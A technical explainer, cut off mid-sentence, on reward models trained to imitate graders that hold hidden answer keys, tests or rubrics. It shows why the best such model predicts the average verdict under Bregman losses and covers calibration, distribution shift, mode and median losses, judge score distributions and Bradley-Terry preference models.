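# Learned imitators of graders with hidden data: why they predict average verdicts, and what policies trained on those averages learn

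## The grader, its hidden data and the imitator

Developers of language models rely heavily on graders. A grader is a person, program or model that looks at an output and returns a verdict, which may be either accept/reject or a score. Often the grader has information that the model being judged never receives, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a private list of marking criteria. This information is not always available, so developers also train models to predict the grader's verdict from the task and output alone, then use those predictions to train further models. There are fairly exact answers to what such a predictor can learn and what a model trained on its predictions ends up doing, and most of them follow from elementary probability.

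Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for the output and $z$ for the hidden data, also known as *privileged information*. The *grader* is a function $g(x, y, z)$ that returns 1 for accept, 0 for reject, or some number in between. The *imitator* is a model $f(x, y)$ that estimates the grader's verdict without $z$. People usually call it a reward model once they use it for training. The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. $z$ can also include a marker's mood or whether an unreliable test happens to fail, so treating $g$ as a fixed function loses no generality.

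### Graders that hold something back

The simplest hidden data is a reference answer. For a maths problem, a checker compares the policy's final answer with the stored solution, and $g$ is 1 when the two match.

For code, $z$ is usually a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its repair must pass all of the tests, which it never sees. The tests can require things the bug report leaves out. In one task they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a correct repair under any other name fails on import. In another, the tests check fixes for three separate issues, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI had engineers review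 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4%, mostly of these two kinds. Because the sample includes only problems that o3 struggled with, the rate across the whole benchmark is presumably lower. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too. Tests that require unstated details are defects in a benchmark, and they are also clear examples of a $z$ that nobody could work out from $x$.

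Open-ended work rarely has one right answer, and there the hidden data tends to be a rubric, a list of criteria for the task at hand. The rubrics in *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, run to between 15 and 40 weighted checkpoints each. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives the arithmetic: a judge returns $m_k = 1$ if the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, each criterion carries a weight $w_k$, and in the simplest case the verdict is the weighted share of criteria met,

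$$g(x, y, z) = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Developers often hide the list from the policy on purpose. The evaluation protocol in *RubricEM* (2026), a paper on training research agents, withholds both the evaluator's prompts and the grading criteria.

People also know things about their own lives that they did not type. Advice to fast is harmless for most healthy adults but risky for someone with an ulcer. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile that professionals had invented. For the most vulnerable profiles, the score for the same answers dropped from 5 to 3. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, ran the comparison on real ChatGPT histories donated by users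 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About a quarter of the conversations that their judge rated low-risk in isolation became high-risk when the judge was also given what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. Both studies used a language model in place of the person, so they show how much circumstances can change a verdict, but not what the users themselves would have said.

### How much the hidden data helps

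In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) set out to measure what a grader gains from privileged information. They took the term from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who used it for extra material that helps a learner. They use it to mean information that only the grader has and that makes grading easier. Examples include reference solutions, guidelines for rating a particular prompt, earlier human ratings, cached search results and written descriptions of an image.

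One of their tests used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Two models answered each question, then human raters and a grader model both compared the answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the grader's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means they rank the comparisons in the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Extra data for the grader | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
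|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| All of these | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The reference answer accounts for most of the grader's agreement with the human raters, probably partly because the raters had the reference answers too. Their verdicts were therefore functions of $z$, and a grader without $z$ could not compute them.

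The gains carry over to other material. On RewardBench, where the grader picks the response that humans preferred, rating guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% and the smaller Flash's from 82.1% to 88.0%. For some categories, Zhou and colleagues distilled the guidelines from rated responses in the benchmark itself, so some of the improvement may come from the grader picking up the benchmark's conventions. On Olympiad-level maths, giving the best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full solutions raised its correlation with human experts by 0.37, to 0.71.

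Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found on a small sample that models stronger than those 2024 graders still need the official answer. Judges built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations under three conditions. Lin measured their agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. It was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer, so the detailed criteria added nothing measurable. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and marks rose by 7.4% of full marks. The correlation measures agreement, not accuracy, but this much disagreement means that at least some of the marks were wrong.

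### Why anyone trains an imitator

The usual reason to build a grader without the hidden data is that, for most tasks, nobody has it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that exact answer checkers exist only where there is a reference answer, which leaves out proofs, partial credit and open-ended questions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, since a proof has no final number to compare. Marking by hand also gets slower as the proofs get harder and the errors subtler. In their method, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, a verifier learned to predict the scores from the problem and proof, and the verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. The verifier also gets the general marking rubric, so $z$ contains only whatever else went into the experts' judgement.

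Even when tests for code exist, they can be a burden to run, because each attempt needs a working copy of the project in an isolated environment. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the run with a model that predicts the test report, but that model takes the tests as input, so it is not an imitator in the sense used here. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on pass-or-fail labels from real test runs. That model is an imitator because it scores an attempt without access to the tests.

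Sometimes the reward has to work where hidden data cannot exist. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) is an early and clear example. Solutions were labeled correct or incorrect using the known final answers. From the problem and the solution alone, the verifier learned to predict the probability that the solution was correct. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest, a step that is needed only when the answer isn't already known.

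Imitators are all trained in much the same way. The grader uses $z$ to judge outputs on a set of tasks, and $f$ is trained to predict the verdicts from the tasks and outputs alone. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), $z$ is the reference. Each training example contains a question, a candidate solution and a label for whether the solution matches the reference, and the model has to produce the label without seeing the reference.

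### Conditional expectation

An imitator that lacks $z$ has to average over it. The relevant average is the *conditional expectation*, the average of a quantity over everything still unknown, given what is known. In an invented example, 100 exam scripts, some with the working shown and some without, each went to either a strict or a lenient marker. The cells give the number that passed.

| | Strict marker | Lenient marker | Either marker |
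|---|---|---|---|
| Working shown | 24 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 34 of 40 |
| No working | 4 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 36 of 60 |
| All scripts | 28 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

Someone who knows nothing about a script should expect it to pass with probability 0.70. Someone who can see the working, but not who marked it, should say 34/40, or 0.85, and for a script without working 0.60. Those last two numbers are conditional expectations. Each is an average over the markers, and the weights differ between the rows. Three quarters of the scripts with working went to the strict marker, against one third of the rest. In general,

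$$\mathbb{E}[g(x, y, z) \mid x, y] = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y)\, g(x, y, z),$$

where $P(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability of each value of the hidden data given the task and the output.

Conditional expectations, weighted by group size, must also average to the overall mean. Forty scripts at 0.85 and sixty at 0.60 give the overall 0.70. This is a check on whether a grader without $z$ is averaging, and the judge in the ChatGPT health study fails it. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge the user's profile, the mean safety score fell by 0.58 to 0.73 points in every country. A predictor of the conditional expectation would have shown no such gap, because its overestimates and underestimates would have cancelled over the whole set. Nobody had trained the judge to match the better-informed verdicts, and without the profile it rated each answer on its face rather than averaging over the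 people who might have asked.

### Training a policy against a reward

Training a policy against a reward $r(x, y)$ means adjusting it so that its outputs score well on average. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

the mean reward over tasks and over the outputs that the policy produces for them. In practice this is a loop. In the experiments of Agnihotri and Kapoor, each step takes 32 problems and samples eight answers to each. The reward model scores all eight, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each, and an update makes the answers above the mean more probable and those below it less so. A small penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

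The policy can be trained without information about where the reward comes from. If the grader supplies the reward, it scores each output using one actual value of $z$. If the imitator supplies it, then $r = f$, and the prediction $f$ is called the *averaged reward* when used as a reward.

### The date 03/04/2026

Suppose a user asks a model to write the date 03/04/2026 in words. Americans would read it as March 4 and most Europeans as April 3, and the request gives no clue. The grader has a hidden note with two entries. The first records which order the user meant, which is month first with probability 0.55 and day first with probability 0.45. The second records whether a reply that gives both readings is acceptable, and is "yes" with probability 0.7. The entries are independent, so their probabilities multiply. For example, the probability that the note contains "month first" and "yes"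 is 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385.

The policy has three possible replies: "March 4, 2026", "April 3, 2026", or both dates with an explanation of which reading leads to which. The grader accepts a single date if it is the one the user meant, and accepts a reply with both dates if the note allows it.

| Hidden note $z$ | Probability | "March 4, 2026" | "April 3, 2026" | Both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month first, both readings allowed | 0.385 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
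| Month first, both readings not allowed | 0.165 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Day first, both readings allowed | 0.315 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Day first, both readings not allowed | 0.135 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reply with a single date is a *committed output*. It fits one possible value of the hidden data, which here is the order the user meant, and fails under the other. The reply with both dates is a *hedged output*. It is meant to be acceptable under either order, so its verdict depends instead on whether the grader accepts hedged replies. No reply earns a 1 in every row. As long as the policy has no access to the note, its choice of reply carries no information about $z$, so the probabilities in the second column stay the same whichever reply the imitator is given.

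## Why the best imitator predicts an average verdict

Suppose a developer collects thousands of requests to write 03/04/2026 in words, has the grader judge a reply to each, and trains an imitator on the requests, replies and verdicts, but not the notes. When the reply is "March 4, 2026", the imitator's input is always the same, but the verdict is 1 about 55% of the time and 0 otherwise. The imitator can give only one prediction for all of those cases. If training penalizes the square of its error, the best prediction is the average verdict, about 0.55.

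To state this in general, treat the task, the output and the hidden data as draws from one joint distribution, and let the loss $\ell(f, g)$ be the penalty for predicting $f$ when the verdict is $g$. Among all functions of $x$ and $y$, the one with the smallest expected loss is

$$f^*(x, y) = \mathbb{E}[g(x, y, z) \mid x, y].$$

The best imitator is the best of all functions, including ones that nobody could write down or train, so real imitators can at most match it. It predicts an average verdict under the two most common losses and the wider family they belong to, but not under every loss.

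### Squared loss

Write $m$ for the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, y]$. For any imitator $f$,

$$(f - g)^2 = (f - m)^2 + 2(f - m)(m - g) + (m - g)^2.$$

Now fix $x$ and $y$ and average over the hidden data. Both $f$ and $m$ are constants here, and $m - g$ averages to zero because $m$ is the average of $g$. The middle term therefore vanishes, and averaging over $x$ and $y$ as well leaves

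$$\mathbb{E}[(f - g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f - m)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(m - g)^2].$$

The last term is the variance that the verdict still has after $x$ and $y$ are fixed. It does not contain $f$, so no imitator can reduce it. The other term reaches zero only when $f = m$ (except perhaps on inputs with probability zero).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the same result for reward models. They define "hidden context" as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or what day it was. A least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average rating over the hidden context. In their setup, the hidden context has the same distribution whichever output someone is rating. The proof above also holds when $P(z \mid x, y)$ changes with $y$, as it did for the exam scripts.

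For the date request, adding the relevant rows of the earlier table gives the best predictions. These are 0.385 + 0.165 = 0.55 for "March 4, 2026", 0.315 + 0.135 = 0.45 for "April 3, 2026", and 0.385 + 0.315 = 0.70 for the reply with both readings. For an accept/reject verdict, the irreducible loss is $m(1 - m)$. The last column shows the imitator's loss if it predicted the likelier verdict instead.

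| Reply | Best prediction | Expected squared loss | Loss from predicting the likelier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March 4, 2026" | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| "April 3, 2026" | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| Both readings | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.30 |

Even the ideal imitator has a large loss here. For the single dates, its loss is only slightly below the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

### Cross-entropy

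Developers usually train on accept/reject verdicts with the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(f, g) = -g \log f - (1 - g)\log(1 - f),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the actual verdict. Since this is linear in $g$, averaging over the hidden data just replaces $g$ with $m$. The derivative of the result with respect to $f$ is

$$\frac{f - m}{f(1 - f)}.$$

This is negative while $f$ is below $m$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $f = m$. The argument uses only linearity, so it also covers graded verdicts between 0 and 1.

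Cross-entropy penalizes false confidence much more than squared loss does. For "March 4, 2026", predicting 0.55 gives an expected loss of 0.688 (with natural logarithms), and predicting 0.9 gives 1.094. Predicting exactly 1 gives an infinite expected loss, because 45% of the time the verdict is 0.

### Bregman losses

Both losses belong to a family named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. Take a convex function $\phi$, meaning one whose graph never dips below any of its tangents. Draw the tangent at the prediction $f$. The *Bregman loss* is the height of the graph above that tangent at the verdict $g$:

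$$D(g, f) = \phi(g) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(g - f).$$

With $\phi(t) = t^2$ this is the squared error. With $\phi(t) = t\log t + (1 - t)\log(1 - t)$ it is the cross-entropy, up to a term that does not depend on the prediction.

The proof for the whole family is about as short as the one for squared loss. Averaging over the hidden data turns the last $g$ into $m$, and subtracting the expected loss at $m$ from the expected loss at $f$ gives

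$$\mathbb{E}[D(g, f) \mid x, y] - \mathbb{E}[D(g, m) \mid x, y] = \phi(m) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(m - f) = D(m, f).$$

This is the height of the convex function $\phi$ above one of its tangents, so it is never negative. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, it is zero only when $f = m$.

Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, show that the converse is also true under mild conditions. If the mean is the best constant prediction for every random variable, the loss must be a Bregman loss. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, credits the version for single numbers to the statistician Leonard Savage. It applies to losses that are never negative, are zero for a perfect prediction, and change smoothly with the prediction.

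Conversely, if the mean is always the best prediction, the slope of the expected loss must be zero at the mean for every distribution of verdicts, including every one with only two outcomes. This forces the slope of the loss to have the form $h(f)(f - g)$, where $h$ does not depend on the verdict. Integrating gives a Bregman loss with $\phi'' = h$. For squared error $h$ is constant, and for cross-entropy it is $1/(f(1 - f))$, which is why cross-entropy penalizes errors so harshly when the prediction is near 0 or 1. Bregman losses therefore differ in how much weight they put on errors at different prediction levels, but the expected loss is always lowest at the mean. If an imitator can't reach that minimum everywhere, it has to compromise, and the choice of loss affects what it learns.

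### Calibration

The grader never returns 0.55, 0.45 or 0.70. A prediction of 0.55 is wrong about every single reply, by 0.45 if the grader accepts and by 0.55 if it rejects. The ideal imitator is nevertheless calibrated. Take all the cases that get the prediction $p$, even if they come from quite different tasks. In each of them the average verdict given $x$ and $y$ is $p$, so the average over all of them is $p$ too:

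$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid f^* = p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, y] \,\big|\, f^* = p\,\big] = p.$$

Calibration is a much weaker property than being the best imitator. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that always predicting the overall average is calibrated but can be inaccurate. If the three date replies are equally common, an imitator that predicts 0.567 for every reply is calibrated, but it can't distinguish the reply that gives both readings from one that gives a single date. Its squared loss is 0.246, against 0.235 for the ideal imitator. The ideal imitator's loss is slightly lower because it distinguishes between the replies, and those distinctions are all that a policy could learn from this reward.

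The software reward model of Shum and colleagues is fairly well calibrated but still misranks many attempts. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the mean prediction and the share of attempts that passed the tests. On attempts by two coding models, the gap was about 0.05. They also measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random successful attempt gets a higher score than a random failed one, and found 0.78 and 0.77. The scores are therefore close to the observed pass rates, but more than a fifth of such pairs are in the wrong order. Even an ideal imitator would get some pairs wrong, because hidden tests can check for behavior that the bug report leaves out. These measurements don't separate errors caused by that missing information from errors caused by the model misjudging code.

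Good calibration seems to matter for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. A policy trained on one model improved steadily, while training on the other became unstable and collapsed. The model that produced steady improvement had a third of the other's calibration error, but its AUC was also 0.095 higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration.

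### Is the loss of the right kind?

The proof requires a Bregman loss, but many reward models use a different loss. Many are trained on pairs of outputs in which someone picked the better one, so what they learn is closer to a vote count than an average. Minimizing absolute error gives the median verdict, and an imitator that reports only the most likely verdict gives the mode.

When the training data consists of the verdicts themselves, though, cross-entropy is the natural choice. Shum and colleagues train their model to output YES or NO for a whole attempt, using the ordinary next-token loss on that one word, which is cross-entropy. Their score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Keeping only the likelier word would have discarded the average that the model learned from this loss. The premise therefore depends on how developers read the imitator's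 output as well as how they train it.

### Limited data and limited models

A more serious worry is that the theorem compares all functions, whereas a real imitator has a fixed architecture and a finite training set. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) shows that, for any Bregman loss, a trained model's expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss of the ideal predictor. Bias is the distance from the ideal predictor to the central prediction of models trained on many different data sets, and variance is how far individual models scatter around that center. More data and better models can reduce the bias and variance, but not the noise, which includes the loss due to the hidden data.

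The other two parts can be large. When Shum and colleagues trained on 500 examples, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Predictions that are off by an average of 48 percentage points are not useful estimates of a conditional expectation.

Limited capacity can also cause miscalibration, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example with one input number and two equally common classes. The inputs of one class are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and those of the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. This happens even though logistic regression could also predict a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated.

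A predictor can be calibrated without reaching the global minimum of the loss. If the grader accepts a share $w$ of all the cases where the predictor outputs $v$, and $w$ differs from $v$, then replacing every $v$ with $w$ lowers the loss. So a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs would lower the loss. A more practical version considers only smooth relabelings. For squared loss, the square of a suitably defined calibration error is at most the amount by which a smooth relabeling could still lower the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this kind of bound to outcomes with more than two classes, which would cover a grader that chooses among several grades.

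A large neural network can represent a smooth relabeling with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have already made these easy improvements. They say this part of the argument is a heuristic, and it also requires the loss on new data to be close to the loss on the training data. They suggest that older image classifiers were miscalibrated because they fitted small data sets too closely. Such overfitting would also explain the poor result with 500 examples.

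For a limited imitator, only a weaker form of the theorem holds. If the imitator is calibrated, its prediction is still an average, $\mathbb{E}[g \mid f]$, which is the mean verdict over all the cases that it scores alike. An imitator that doesn't use some feature of the output averages over that feature as well as over $z$. Its limitations therefore make the average broader without bringing the prediction any closer to the individual verdict.

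### Hidden data that shows through

Sometimes the imitator can predict the hidden data. If $x$ and $y$ determine $z$ completely, the average runs over a single value and the best imitator reproduces the grader exactly. An imitator trained on the original fix for a software bug might be able to predict which function name the hidden tests require.

Partial clues are more common, and with them the best imitator still predicts an average, but over a narrower group of requests. Suppose that 40% of the date requests contain a British spelling such as "colour", and that 90% of the users who wrote those requests meant the day first, compared with 15% of the other users. The overall share who meant the day first is still 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45. But the best prediction for "March 4, 2026" is now 0.10 for requests with the British spelling and 0.85 for the others. The irreducible squared loss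 falls from 0.2475 to 0.1125.

It falls by 0.135, which is exactly the variance of the imitator's new predictions. For a given set of verdicts, any clue that reduces the unexplained variance increases the variance of the predictions by the same amount. The theorem holds for any degree of overlap between $z$ and what the imitator can see. The overlap affects only how much of the variation in verdicts the imitator still has to average over.

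The output, like the task, can provide information about the hidden note. If the author of a reply knew which date the user meant, their reply would reveal something about the note, and $P(z \mid x, y)$ would depend on who wrote $y$.

### Verdicts that are only hard to compute

For a maths problem with one correct answer, nothing is hidden in the sense used so far, because the problem determines the reference answer. So $x$ and $y$ determine the verdict, and the conditional expectation is always 0 or 1. The verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* still gave probabilities in between because it could not reliably work out the answer.

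*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) develops a theory of such averages. In its opening example, a car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers a bet that the number is composite. Nobody can factor it in their head. But about 6% of numbers of that size are prime, and an easy check shows that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimated probability that it is prime to about 22%. That is a sensible estimate for someone with little time, even though the number is definitely composite (271 × 28099).

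To make this precise, they consider a yes/no question about inputs drawn from a distribution that depends on a size parameter $k$. Let $\chi(x)$ be the correct answer, 1 or 0. They restrict attention to algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$. Such an algorithm $P$ is an optimal estimator if, for every rival $Q$ that also runs in polynomial time,

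$$\mathbb{E}[(P - \chi)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(Q - \chi)^2] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. This is the squared-loss criterion from before, with "all functions" replaced by "all functions that an efficient algorithm can compute".

Cryptography provides an extreme case. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Some have a hard-core predicate, a yes/no fact about the input that no efficient algorithm can guess from the output noticeably better than a coin toss. If the function never maps two inputs to the same output, the output determines this fact. Kosoy and Appel prove that the constant ½ is still an optimal estimator for it. An efficient imitator that sees only the output therefore can't tell a verdict based on this fact from one based on a hidden coin toss.

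These estimators behave much like ordinary conditional expectations. Under some technical conditions they are calibrated, meaning that among inputs with estimates between $a$ and $b$, the share of yes answers lies between $a$ and $b$, up to an error that grows when such inputs are rare.

The theorems probably don't apply directly to trained networks. Some problems have an optimal estimator only if the algorithm is given a short string of precomputed "advice", which can be very hard or even impossible to compute. Training a network also doesn't search through all efficient algorithms. But the theory does show that averaging over what one can't compute is coherent, and that the best predictor under a computational limit can give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

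More time to reason can reduce only one of the two sources of uncertainty. An imitator can use that time to check a calculation and move its prediction towards 0 or 1, but it can't work out what is in the note by reasoning about "March 4, 2026".

### One fixed distribution

The conditional expectation is specific to one distribution of tasks, outputs and hidden data. If the developer moves the date service to a country where only 5% of users put the month first, the imitator will still predict 0.55 for "March 4, 2026", but the grader will accept only 5% of those replies. The theorem still holds, since 0.55 was the right average for the training data, but it doesn't cover the new users.

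The ideal imitator computes its average separately for each pair of $x$ and $y$, so its predictions stay correct if some pairs become more frequent and others rarer, provided that they all occurred in training. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar result for efficient estimators. If an efficient algorithm reweights the inputs, an optimal estimator remains optimal given enough advice, though the guarantee weakens as the weight concentrates on rare cases. The imitator's predictions can become wrong when $P(z \mid x, y)$ changes, which can happen when a different policy writes the outputs.

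Developers also change the distribution when they balance their training data. Gneiting shows that weighting the squared loss by a function $w$ of the outcome moves the best prediction from the mean to $\mathbb{E}[g\,w(g)]/\mathbb{E}[w(g)]$. Keeping more of the rejected examples has the same effect. If rejected replies are eight times as likely to be kept as accepted ones, the best prediction for "March 4, 2026" becomes 0.55/(0.55 + 8 × 0.45), or about 0.13. It becomes 0.09 for "April 3, 2026" and 0.23 for the reply that gives both readings. The replies stay in the same order, but none of these predictions equals the reply's real acceptance rate.

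An experiment by Shum and colleagues lets us check this. They varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in a training set of fixed size, then tested the reward models on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67% of the test tasks. If the share of successes in training sets the average prediction, the calibration error should be roughly the difference between that share and 0.67.

| Successes to failures | Share of successes | Distance from 0.67 | Calibration error | AUC |
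|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.121 | 0.755 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.157 | 0.734 |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.371 | 0.736 |
| 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.299 | 0.742 |
| 1:8 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.541 | 0.738 |

The fit is fairly good for such a crude calculation. The AUC hardly changes, as expected if the mix mostly shifts the scores without reordering them. The 1:4 row doesn't fit the pattern, and neither does a second set of attempts, by a weaker model that solves 52% of the tasks. On those attempts, a 1:1 mix should have been the best calibrated, but 2:1 was better (0.080 against 0.132). The training tasks also came from different collections than the test tasks, so the mix was not the only thing that changed.

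## Losses under which the imitator does not learn the mean

Even with unlimited data from the right distribution, an imitator learns the average verdict only if predicting that average minimizes its expected loss. Gneiting calls a loss *consistent* for a summary of a distribution, such as the mean or median, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected loss. Bregman losses are consistent for the mean. Under losses that are consistent for other summaries, a predictor that reports the exact mean can do worse than one that uses almost no information.

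Gneiting shows this with a simulated asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knows how the price is generated and predicts its true mean each day. Another predicts 0.05 every day. The first has a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the second has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Most of the prices are small and a few are very large, so the median is less than half the mean, and a forecaster who predicts the median has a lower average absolute error than both, 0.86.

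### Hard verdicts

The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for any other. The expected loss from predicting the verdict $v$ is therefore

$$1 - P(g = v \mid x, y),$$

which is lowest when $v$ is the most probable verdict, the *mode*. For an accept/reject grader, the best imitator under this loss accepts whenever the conditional expectation $m$ is above one half. (If verdicts are continuous scores, an exact match has probability zero, so the loss has to allow some tolerance $c$. Gneiting notes that the best prediction is then the midpoint of the most probable interval of width $2c$.)

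Gradient descent can't use this loss directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere, but developers can minimize it in other ways. They might round a calibrated prediction to 0 or 1, or use reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes a verdict, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the grader's. The judge then maximizes its reward by always writing the more likely verdict.

In the date example, such an imitator rejects "April 3, 2026" (0.45) and accepts both "March 4, 2026" (0.55) and the reply that gives both readings (0.70). The last two earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. If the policy settles on "March 4, 2026", the grader will accept 55% of its replies when it could have accepted 70%. On a harder task, where every output has less than a 50% chance of being accepted, the imitator would reject everything and the policy would learn nothing.

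Absolute loss, $|f - g|$, leads to the *median*. Raising $f$ slightly increases the loss for every verdict below $f$ and reduces it by the same amount for every verdict above, so the best $f$ has half of the probability on each side. When the only verdicts are 0 and 1, the expected loss is

$$m(1 - f) + (1 - m)f = m + (1 - 2m)f.$$

This is linear in $f$, so it is minimized at $f = 1$ if $m$ is above one half and at $f = 0$ if $m$ is below. For accept/reject verdicts, the median is therefore the same as the mode, and an imitator trained on absolute error outputs 0 or 1 even though it could output any number in between.

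When verdicts can give partial credit, the mode, median and mean can all differ. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of scoring 0, a 25% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 35% chance of scoring 1. The mode is 0, the median is 0.5 and the mean is 0.475.

Making the loss asymmetric doesn't help much. If the loss penalizes predicting too high 1.5 times as much as predicting too low, the best prediction is the 40% quantile instead of the median, and the imitator accepts only when $m$ is above 0.6. This threshold happens to separate the reply with both readings from "March 4, 2026", but the imitator then scores the two single dates the same. With any such threshold, an imitator of an accept/reject grader can give only two scores.

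### Reading a judge's probabilities

A language model used as a judge and asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score. The most likely score is the mode, and the average of all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities, is the mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on benchmarks where people had picked the better of two responses. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

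Ties explain much of the difference in accuracy between the mode and the mean. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time on RewardBench, the mode gave both responses the same score in 35% of the comparisons. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the response that people preferred 69% of the time. Overall accuracy was 72.2% with the mode, 73.6% with the median and 79.3% with the mean. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows how the mean can separate responses that the mode ties, by constructing pairs of distributions that have the same mode but different expected scores. In a more recent comparison across judges and datasets, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the expected score usually agreed better with human ratings than the most likely score did.

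Having the judge reason before it scores can remove the mean's advantage over the mode. Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation first narrowed the distribution of scores. For Llama on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.101 to 0.060 of the scale, and the accuracy of the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. They suggest that the explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and removes its initial uncertainty. These judges were prompted rather than trained on a grader's verdicts, so their probabilities need not match any acceptance rate. Even so, the mean of a poorly calibrated distribution was usually more informative than its mode.

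### Training on comparisons

Most reward models learn from annotators' choices between two outputs, since people find choosing easier than giving a calibrated score. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the predominant approach. Each output $a$ gets a score $r(a)$, and the model's probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

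$$\sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Training chooses the scores that minimize the cross-entropy on the annotators' choices.

Cross-entropy is a Bregman loss, so a model free to give any probability for each pair would learn the average vote, which is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. That share doesn't measure how much better they think $a$ is. The Bradley-Terry model also has to derive every pair's probability from one score per output, and real vote shares often don't fit this form. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model then learns the closest fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

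Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the resulting scores mean when the comparisons depend on hidden data. Let $u(a, z)$ be the utility of output $a$ when the hidden data is $z$. It is a graded verdict that can take any value. Let $p(a, b)$ be the probability, averaged over $z$, that $a$ has the higher utility, with ties counting one half. The *Borda count* of $a$ is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the set $A$ of possible outputs:

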